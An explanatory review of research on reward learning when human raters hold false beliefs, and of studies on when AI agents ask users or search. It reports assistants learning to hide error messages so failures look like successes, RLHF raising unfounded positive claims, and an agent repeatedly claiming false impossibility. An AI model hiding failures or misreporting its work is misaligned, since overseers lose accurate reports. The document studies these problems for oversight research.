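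Some versions of the first approach let a rater's reliability vary with the subject. This comes closest to detecting false beliefs, because a rater who usually agrees with others but disagrees about traffic may be badly informed about traffic. But that rater may also have unusual priorities when travelling. A more direct test would be to show the raters a traffic report and let them vote again. Those who only wanted the fastest route would switch to the bus, unless they doubted the report.

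## What does a reward model learn when raters are mistaken about the facts?

When raters misjudge the facts, standard training rewards whatever looks good to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and approved, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

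A developer who knew what the raters believed could treat their approval as approval of the grasp they thought they saw. The developer can then learn what the raters want even when they are wrong about what happened. This doesn't always work, because some of the things raters want don't affect any of their judgements.

### Judging from a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what an assistant does. Let s be the full sequence of states the assistant passes through, and G(s) its *return*, which is the total reward along the way. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each sequence given the observation o. The rater then values the log at its expected return,

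(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences. When comparing two logs, the rater chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected returns in place of rewards.

Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it gives each sequence the value that the rater gave its log. If the same sequence always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the learned return is, apart from a constant,

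G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs, when it should maximize average G, written J. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

The two averages would be equal if the rater knew the assistant's policy and how the environment works, and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater would know how often a clean log hides a failure and would lower the log's score accordingly. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

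### A hidden error message

In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1, CUDA is worth a further 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures a little more than open ones, so a hidden failure is worth −6. A success appears in the log either way.

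Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped after installing them, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failed CUDA installation, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely gives this log a value of −2.

| Policy | True return | Return as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
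| Install CUDA and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to discard errors. An open failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, while a hidden one gets −2, the same as any silent log. Discarding errors stops giving the higher return only when the rater thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability above 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained a small simulated assistant at many values of this probability, and its behaviour changed where the theory predicted.

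A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, they estimate the value of stopping as 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4. They correctly estimate the value of trying to install CUDA with errors showing as −2.5. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a silent log.

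### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G and the underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs, with negative values set to 0. They average each error over the sequences a policy produces, and compare the policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the reference, it makes the rater overestimate more (a higher average E⁺) and looks better overall (a higher J_obs). The assistant that discards errors has an average E⁺ of 1.5, compared with 0 for the assistant that shows them. This definition doesn't require intent. It follows an account of deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

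A policy shows *overjustification* if its average E⁻ and its J are both lower than the reference's. The rater underestimates it less, but it does worse by the rater's own standards. With the suspicious rater, stopping after installing the drivers has an E⁻ of 5.4. Openly attempting to install CUDA reduces E⁻ to 0 but also reduces the true return from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and has no time left to discuss what to do next.

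They prove that a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs. The proof assumes that each sequence always produces the same log.

For any policy, J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻. The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first, so its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher average E⁺ or a lower average E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs makes it deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J makes it overjustification.

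### Training that models the rater's beliefs

If the developer knows B, training can look for returns that explain the rater's choices given what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater on two tasks: the CUDA task and one in which the assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. By default, NumPy's installer reports only errors, so a successful install logs nothing. The assistant can instead request a long report, which the rater would rather not see. Compared with stopping after Python, a success without the long report is worth 5, a success with it 4, and a failure −1. NumPy installs successfully half the time.

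| Task | What the rater thinks of a silent log | Best policy | Standard training | Training that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install, show errors | Installs, discards errors | Installs, discards errors |
| CUDA, 10% success | 90% likely to hide a failure | Stop after drivers | Installs, shows errors | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% success | 90% likely to mean success | Install quietly | Stops after Python | Installs quietly |
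| NumPy, 50% success | 10% likely to mean success | Install quietly | Installs with long report | Installs quietly |

In the third case, the optimistic rater scores a silent log 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 higher than stopping is really worth. The assistant can get this extra credit by doing nothing after installing Python, so standard training teaches it to stop. In the fourth case, the rater gives a quiet success so little credit that the assistant learns to produce the unwanted report to prove it succeeded.

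Modelling the rater's beliefs leads to the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes, the second CUDA case, to luck, because their theory predicts that the rater's choices leave the same kind of gap there as in the case that failed.

### What the choices leave open

In the CUDA task, a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages. The rater's choices therefore show only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. Suppose the rater thinks the two kinds are equally likely. CUDA is really worth 10 in both cases, but the rater would make the same choices if it were worth −10 with errors showing and 30 with errors discarded, because the average would still be 10. An assistant trained on those values would always discard errors, even though the training modelled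 the rater's beliefs correctly.

To state this in general, let Γ be the operation that adds up rewards along each sequence, so that a reward function R gives the return G = Γ·R. The rater's choices depend on G only through B·G. If some other function G′ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible log, so that B·G′ = 0, then G and G + G′ lead to the same choices. The functions with this property form the *kernel* of B, written ker B. G′ must also be a return that some reward function could produce, which means that it belongs to the *image* of Γ, written im Γ. Lang and colleagues call the overlap,

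ker B ∩ im Γ,

the *ambiguity*. They prove that, apart from a constant, the choices determine the return exactly if this set contains only zero. Otherwise, even unlimited comparisons can't identify it.

The NumPy task has no ambiguity, although its silent log also has two explanations. The rater's other choices show how much worse it is to fail at NumPy without Python than with it, and this difference is the value of Python. Adding it to the value of doing nothing gives the value of stopping after Python. If the developer knows that the rater assigns a probability of 0.9 to a quiet success, they can then divide the 4.5 of extra credit by 0.9 to recover the true value of 5.

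The remaining uncertainty in the CUDA task is about what the rater wants, so inspecting the computer wouldn't resolve it. The developer could ask the rater whether they mind discarded errors, or include the command in the log so that the two kinds of success look different.

Without some such step, the training method has to pick among returns that explain the choices equally well. Lang and colleagues construct a case where some of these returns lead to worse policies than standard training does. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. A developer would still need a fairly accurate account of what each rater thought had happened, and raters' beliefs differ.

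### Beliefs about what happens next

The raters so far were mistaken about what had already happened. A rater can also see every step correctly and be wrong about where it leads. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study people who compare short stretches of behaviour that stop before the task is finished. They consider three ways in which a person might score such a stretch, where r is the reward for taking action a in state s and s_T is the state at the end:

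- The *partial return*, Σ r(s, a), counts only the rewards within the stretch.
- The *cumulative advantage*, Σ Δ(s, a), adds up how each action compares with the best one available. The best action scores 0 and worse ones score below 0.
- The *bootstrapped return*, Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T), adds the rewards within the stretch to V(s_T), which is how much reward the person expects to follow from the final state.

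Suppose a robot is on the second of seven squares in a row, with a treasure on the seventh. Each step has a reward of −1, and the person wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly. Stretch A moves the robot one square left, and stretch B moves it two squares right. A has the higher partial return, −1 against −2. But most people would prefer B, since it leaves the robot three steps from the treasure instead of six. B has the higher bootstrapped return, −2 − 3 = −5 against −1 − 6 = −7.

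Now suppose the person wrongly believes that the row wraps round, so that a robot going off the left end comes back on the right. This person thinks A leaves the robot one step from the treasure. Under that belief A scores −1 − 1 = −2, and the person prefers it.

An assistant that assumes cumulative advantage, and correctly models the row as not wrapping round, infers that moving left seemed best because the left end offers a large reward. It therefore sends the robot there. An assistant that assumes bootstrapped return can explain the choice by a high V at the left end, without changing the reward.

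The assistant can separate r from V because people can compare stretches of different lengths, including a single square with no move. It can infer the size of each gap in value from how often people choose one option over the other. For the mistaken person, being on the first square is worth 1 more than being on the second, but starting on the second and moving to the first is worth the same as just being on the second. The move must therefore have a reward of −1. A person who knows the row doesn't wrap round values being on the first square 1 less than being on the second, and starting on the second and moving to the first 2 less, so the reward is again −1. The assistant learns the same goal from both people, even though they disagree about the best route.

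Carla's attendance alone couldn't show whether she wanted the certificate. Her choice between a term that ended with a certificate and one that ended without it would show what the certificate was worth to her, whatever she believed about her own college.

### The alignment theorem and its limits

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person imagines the future unfolding in some way, which can be entirely wrong, and prefers one shorter stretch of events to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine following from the first.

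The *alignment theorem* then has two parts. First, there is a pair of functions r and V whose bootstrapped returns match the person's preferences between stretches. Second, in any such pair, r correctly describes the person's preferences between complete futures. The assistant can therefore keep r, discard V and plan with its own knowledge of how the world works.

The second axiom also requires that, in the imagined future, the long-run frequency of each state does not depend on where the stretch ended. This rules out a person who believes that some mistakes have permanent consequences, such as a robot falling into a hole it can never leave.

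They tested the method with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares and stay there. One knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls, and the other believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both. The typical error fell to 0.1 after about 15,000 comparisons, on a scale where the worst square has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1.

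Learning was much slower when the person's expectations about the future varied more from square to square, because those expectations then influenced the choices more than the rewards did. Comparing stretches that ended on the same square helped, since V(s_T) is then the same for both and cancels out. A developer could use this even without modelling beliefs, by choosing pairs that end in the same state.

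Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens if the assistant assumes the wrong kind of scoring. The table shows whether it can learn a reward function that matches what the person wants, given unlimited data and correct knowledge of the environment:

| How the person scores | Assistant assumes partial return | Assistant assumes cumulative advantage | Assistant assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
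| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The safest choice is to assume bootstrapped return, but the third row is a serious exception. A rater who rewards the robot for what looked like a good decision, but is wrong about how the world works, will mislead an assistant under all three assumptions. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped formula exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how closely real raters follow it. The method also assumes that raters see the states that matter to them, so it doesn't cover the hidden error message. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their method with the approach of Lang and colleagues.

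### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Most reward learning still assumes partial return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this assumption can go badly wrong even if the rater's beliefs are correct. They prove that when raters who score by bootstrapped return compare single steps from the same state, standard training learns V and treats it as the reward. In chess, for example, a player may prefer lines that capture the opponent's queen because they lead to a win, but standard training would reward the capture itself.

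This can be harmful even though the assistant would be working towards things that people consider useful. Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a reward of, say, 20. It then returns to the common state. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes 102 steps, and the agent earns 19/102, or about 0.19, per step.

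Now suppose training gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because people are pleased to see the agent get that far. With this reward, a full cycle earns 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually gets −1 per step, so an error of two points on one state leads to the worst possible result.

The example depends on the agent being able to reach the goal only rarely and to stay at the intermediate stage indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect more complex environments to share these features, but leave a general theorem to future work.

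### Raters with their own concepts

*When Your AIs Deceive You* assumes that the rater assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states. Nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines has beliefs that detailed. Lang and Forré instead describe a rater who thinks in terms of a few *features*, such as whether a piece of code works or contains a security flaw. Each feature has a true strength λ, a strength ε that the rater believes it has, and a value R that the rater places on it. The true return is the sum of λ × R over all features, and the rater's score is the sum of ε × R.

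In one of their examples, raters judging code can miss a security flaw. To put numbers on it, suppose a rater values working code at 1 and a security flaw at −5. A working program with a flaw is then worth −4, but a rater who misses the flaw gives it 1. If this rater never notices flaws, their scores would be the same whether they valued flaws at −5 or +5, and an assistant could then learn to add flaws on purpose.

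Suppose the developer also shows the rater a working program with a flaw they do notice. The rater gives it −4, which shows that a flaw is worth −5 to them. The developer can then correct the first program's score from 1 to −4. A rater can therefore be wrong about many examples and still reveal what they want, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the scores determine the true return if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believed were present in some example. But the developer has to know which flaws the rater missed. For the first program, this means knowing both that it contains a flaw and that the rater didn't see it.

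### When the rater's beliefs are only roughly known

A developer won't know exactly which concepts a rater uses or how strongly the rater believes each one applies. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the true model of the rater's beliefs. They say a model *covers* the true one if, for every set of values the rater might have, it can reproduce both the true returns and the scores the rater would give. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that explain the rater's scores will give the correct return.

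The two requirements conflict because a richer model is more likely to cover the truth but can also explain the same scores in more ways, so it is at least as ambiguous as a simpler one. Knowledge about what people want can reduce this ambiguity. In one example, a robot has to press a button, and a rater watching its hand from below can't tell how high it is. Some ambiguity remains if the rater might value a press differently when the scene is rotated or reflected. It disappears once the developer assumes that these changes don't affect the value of a press.

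For practical use, they propose taking the features from inside a large AI model. The model would process the full record of what happened to obtain λ, and only what the rater saw to obtain ε. This could be enough when the rater lacks information. When the rater has the information but doesn't understand it, the developer might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a version from earlier in training that might have similar blind spots. The developer would then fit values to the rater's scores using ε, and apply them to λ.

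Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary proposal and report no experiments. They acknowledge that a prompted model might imitate a person's answers without its internal features changing to match the person's beliefs. If those features represented a security flaw that the rater missed, training would link the rater's good score to the flaw. Their proof requires exact coverage, and they leave a theory of approximate coverage to future work.

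### Do language models learn to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known evidence for a time. The researchers gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. They reported that RLHF made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks.

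That evidence now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind it and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In the programming task, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so no model of human judgement was involved. These criticisms don't affect the mathematical argument of Lang and colleagues, which shows what training would favour if it found the best policy, but not how often real training finds that policy.

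*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a large effect in a different setting. RLHF raised the rate at which a model made explicitly positive claims from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the truth. The model also more often asserted things to which it internally assigned a low probability. After such training, a confident answer is weak evidence of how certain the model is about the world, so users lose a signal that they should check the facts. These figures measure the model's claims, not how many people believed them.

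*RLHS* (2025) traces the problem to when people give feedback. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict whether the product will meet their needs, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making that prediction more optimistic. The paper proposes simulating what happens after the shopper acts on the advice, and only then collecting the rating. In Marklund and Van Roy's terms, the simulation replaces part of the person's expectation V with an outcome they can judge. The raters who didn't know about the roadworks would see the tram arrive late before they rated the answer that recommended it. But if the simulation also left out the roadworks, its error would affect the ratings in the same way as the raters' own mistake.

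Measuring whether a model misleads people also requires keeping track of what they believe. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares five measures of deception with human ratings over four conversational tasks. *Belief misalignment*, which is based on the gap between what the listener believes and the truth, had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.788, while the other measures ranged from 0.584 to 0.738. The paper then uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce deception. Like the overestimation error E⁺, this measure requires a record of both the truth and the person's beliefs, which a single approval score does not contain.

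## Do language model agents know when to ask the user and when to look for themselves?

When an agent with tools is missing information during a task, it can usually either ask the user or look for itself. Tests published in 2026 show that agents often fail to ask, sometimes even when the request gives no goal. When they do ask, they often ask about something the user has already said.

Agents can go wrong in three ways:

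- **Guessing silently.** The agent picks one reading of the request and acts on it without telling the user.
- **Asking for a fact it could have looked up.** The airline agent that asked a traveller for a ticket number, when the number was in the records, made this mistake.
- **Searching for an answer only the user has.** An agent could read every flight in the database without learning whether "later" meant this evening or next week.

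In the meeting-room example, asking a needless question or searching fruitlessly was even worse than guessing silently, and taking the right step was far better. Benchmarks usually count how often agents ask, but few record whether the agent could have found the answer elsewhere. The evidence is therefore much better on silent guessing than on needless questions.

### Guessing when a request is incomplete

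Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, adapted 48 office, file and programming tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context includes the files, data sources, environment and tools involved, and the constraints are what the agent may do or open. In the complete version of one task, the user asks for the number of lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the user asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and when it is missing, the user only gives the file's location.

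They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, and the July and August 2026 versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro. Each model ran in four *harnesses*, the programs that assemble a model's context and run its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column estimates how many more runs would have succeeded if someone had.

| Version of the request | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Asked a question | Estimated gain from answers |
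|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
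| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

Agents asked the user in less than a third of runs, even when the request didn't state a goal. Some of the rest didn't guess either. Of 141 runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness with a missing goal, 112 broke no rule but left the task unfinished, and in 57 of those the agent never asked anything.

To estimate the gain, Huang and colleagues assigned each run that contained a question the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. With a missing goal, this raises the success rate of those runs by 75.5 points. Since agents asked in 31.8% of runs, the overall gain is 0.318 × 75.5, or about 24 points. The average gain over the two goal versions is about 15 points. The calculation assumes that an answer would restore everything the request left out. The estimated gain is also limited by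 how few agents asked. If agents had asked in every run with a missing goal and received a full answer, the same method would put the gain at 64 points.

Agents never succeeded when constraints were missing, but this is weak evidence about their judgement. In the complete version of a meeting-scheduling task, the agent must not open certain protected material. The version with missing constraints omits this rule and includes an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", but opening the protected material still counts as a violation. The agent could have learned the rule only from the user, and the request gave it no reason to ask.

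None of the six versions isolates uncertainty about the world. The context versions come closest, but they mix it with uncertainty about intent. In a sales-report task, the complete version specifies which data source is authoritative and how to submit the result, while the version with missing context omits both. An agent can find the submission tool by listing its tools, but the user may have to decide which data source is authoritative. The low success rates on the context versions therefore don't show whether agents had trouble finding facts or working out what the user meant.

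### Why one model's rate of asking varies

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The averages for the five models ranged from 6.8% to 18.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but in 3.0% in another harness, OpenClaw.

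Two other studies show similar variation. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) both gave agents incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, and a tool for questioning a simulated user. The studies had three models in common, all from late 2025.

| Model | Asked, in Pu and colleagues | Asked, in Gulati and colleagues |
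|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |

The models rank in the same order in both studies, but their rates differ widely. The first study used 13 underlying tasks and the second only seven, and the instructions and software may also have differed. A figure such as 52% therefore describes a model in one set-up. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's 52% as over-asking, but every request had something missing, so the rate alone isn't evidence that the questions were unnecessary.

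What an agent is told about the user can also change how much it asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was in a live session waiting to answer questions, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 trials, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Compared with having nobody to ask, its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one. It asked fewer questions when told the user was busy, as a value-of-information calculation would recommend, and gained more per question on average.

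### Which gaps can an agent fill by itself?

Pu and colleagues built their test by removing information from long tasks that agents could already do, at least in part. A language model picked out pieces of each request that stated a goal, a constraint, an input (such as which dataset to use) or context (such as who "the team" is). The researchers deleted one or two pieces at a time and ran agents several times on the result. They kept 285 incomplete requests, of three types:

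- In 121, agents always failed without the missing information.
- In 94, some runs succeeded and the outcomes varied.
- In 70, agents reliably succeeded anyway.

This is a useful way to find gaps that matter, because it relies on what agents do rather than whether a sentence looks vague. But it doesn't distinguish looking something up from guessing it correctly. An agent might resolve its uncertainty about the world by listing a folder and finding only one dataset there, or it might pick the right dataset out of five because it was lucky or has a good idea of what users usually mean.

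The gains from asking varied widely. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts. In MCP-Atlas, agents work with various software tools, and in SWE-Bench Pro they repair real code.

| Model and tasks | Complete request | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
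| GPT-5.2, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

On the MCP-Atlas tasks, asking the user helped at least as much when an input was missing as when a goal was missing. Access to the user raised success by 27 to 43 points for missing inputs and by 23 to 33 points for missing goals, depending on the model. When only context was missing, agents already succeeded on 75% to 92% of tasks without help, so asking could add little.

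Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. In a separate comparison, Pu and colleagues replaced details with phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" and found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions. An omission may be easier to notice, which fits the results for goals in *AM-BENCH*, where agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous.

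### When does an answer stop being useful?

An agent can also ask the right question too late. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure the effect of delay, they took 84 of the incomplete requests from *LHAW* and prevented the agents from asking questions. A simulated user instead volunteered the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the complete task normally takes.

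These are the success rates on MCP-Atlas, again counting a task as solved if one of three attempts worked:

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. Their table supports this only weakly. At 30%, both kinds of information had lost about three-quarters of the benefit they had at 10%, but goal information still raised success by 10 points and input information by only 3. The clearest difference is that goal information helped much more to begin with. Some of the groups compared were also small,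 with as few as five combinations of model and task.

The agents asked late when left to decide for themselves. In sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then, being told the goal would have added only about 4 points.

### Searching for an answer only the user has

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They took questions that need several steps of research and made some of the steps ambiguous, so that more than one person, film, version or standard could fit. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 of these ambiguities. For each ambiguity, a simulated user had a clue that would settle it. They tested 11 models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, including Claude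 Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Without a hint that anything might be unclear, the models asked between 0.07 and 0.84 questions per task, although each task contained about 2.2 ambiguities on average. The results below come from nine of the models, on a set of 146 ambiguous steps:

| What the agent did | Average share of steps passed |
|---|---|
| Guessed straight away | 56.5% |
| Searched at length, then guessed | 51.9% |
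| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, and fails because it doesn't ask the user. But the agents chose their own approach, so those that searched longest may have been on the hardest steps, which could explain the gap of about 5 points between the two kinds of guessing. Asking had a much larger advantage, partly because the simulated user's clue was designed to settle which candidate was right.

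The agents were better at noticing when the user's question contained a factual mistake, which search results are likely to contradict. They had more trouble when two people fitted a description equally well, or when the user had not said which ranking to use. In these cases the search results don't contradict either reading, so an agent can pick one and find a well-supported answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask.

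Across ten models, a reminder to look out for ambiguity raised the score for detecting it from 45.3% to 64.9%, but raised final accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Knowing when to ask was also a separate skill from asking useful questions. Qwen3.6-Max hardly ever asked, yet 89.5% of its questions let it proceed with the task.

The agents in *AM-BENCH* also seem to have searched when they could have asked. Ambiguous context raised their average use of text tokens by 69%, from about 107,000 to 181,000 per run. For 27 tasks, Huang and colleagues could track whether GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness consulted irrelevant sources. It did so in 75% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1% of runs with complete requests. Over all 48 tasks, it asked the user in only 7% of runs with ambiguous context. The agent still finished the task in about half the runs where it consulted irrelevant sources.

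### Asking users for facts

Only the user can say what they want, and they may also be the best source for some facts about the world. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which details matter most when people ask an agent to fix software. They sorted the information missing from 112 unclear bug reports into six categories, including error messages, expected behaviour and implementation details. They then removed different combinations of these from other reports and tested an agent based on an open model, Seed OSS 36B, on 700 of the edited reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

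Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the categories using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the pieces of information behind it. Error information had the highest average value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098 and expected behaviour at 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so they treat the order as a trend. The paper is also inconsistent about how often each category is missing from real reports. A table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but the text gives these figures the other way round.

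If the trend holds, much of what a coding agent needs from its user is factual information. An error message records what the program did, whereas the expected behaviour is what the user wants it to do. An agent should handle the two differently because it may be able to reproduce the error itself if it can run the program. The agent in this study could run code, so error information from the user presumably helped with errors it had not managed to reproduce.

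Users can't supply some of the facts an agent needs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the original bug report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to concern things a user could see, such as which web address appears in an error message. A question about the internal state of a cache manager might be important, but the user probably can't answer it. The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. With CLARITI asking the questions, the agent fixed 36.8% of the reported bugs, as many as when GPT-5 asked them, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

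None of these studies measured how often agents ask for facts they could have looked up, though some came close. In *LHAW*, a language model judge found excessive questioning in 8% of the trials in which Gemini 3 Flash asked questions and 38% of those in which GPT-5.2 did, but that label also covers questions about trivial matters. *CONTRA* (2026) proposes a way to choose which questions coding agents ask. It reports that models deciding for themselves often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method based on disagreement between sample programs asks many unnecessary ones.

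*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a single project in which a person worked with coding agents to speed up low-level software. The agents asked the person 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current result. They also claimed 126 times that something was impossible or had reached a limit. At each turning point the study examined, the agent made a new measurement only after the person questioned its conclusion, although it could have made that measurement earlier.

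One remedy is to look first and ask afterwards. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent inspects the materials for a new piece of software, questions a simulated client about what is unclear or missing, and then starts programming. The test scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the finished software. But the instructions require the agent to ask about critical details, so the test can't show whether the agent would ask unprompted.

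### Results for models of late 2026

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. The agents used a web browser to do 74 tasks, such as comparing products or booking a stay. A language model played 44 users, among them experts, retired people and busy managers. It rewrote the requests in each user's words, sometimes leaving things out, and answered the agent's questions.

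The average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. Most models still rarely asked the user questions. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra did so in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while the other seven did so in 5% or fewer.

Of the 609 questions agents asked across all tasks, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were about no requirement at all. Some of the repetition was reasonable, because some users had asked to review the work before the agent sent or booked anything, and agents often asked them to confirm.

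Li, Cao and colleagues found that requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its performance on the rewritten requests. Its score went from 0.434 to 0.421. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time. If the agent had checked the site first, it could have seen which years were available and asked the user whether 2024 would do.

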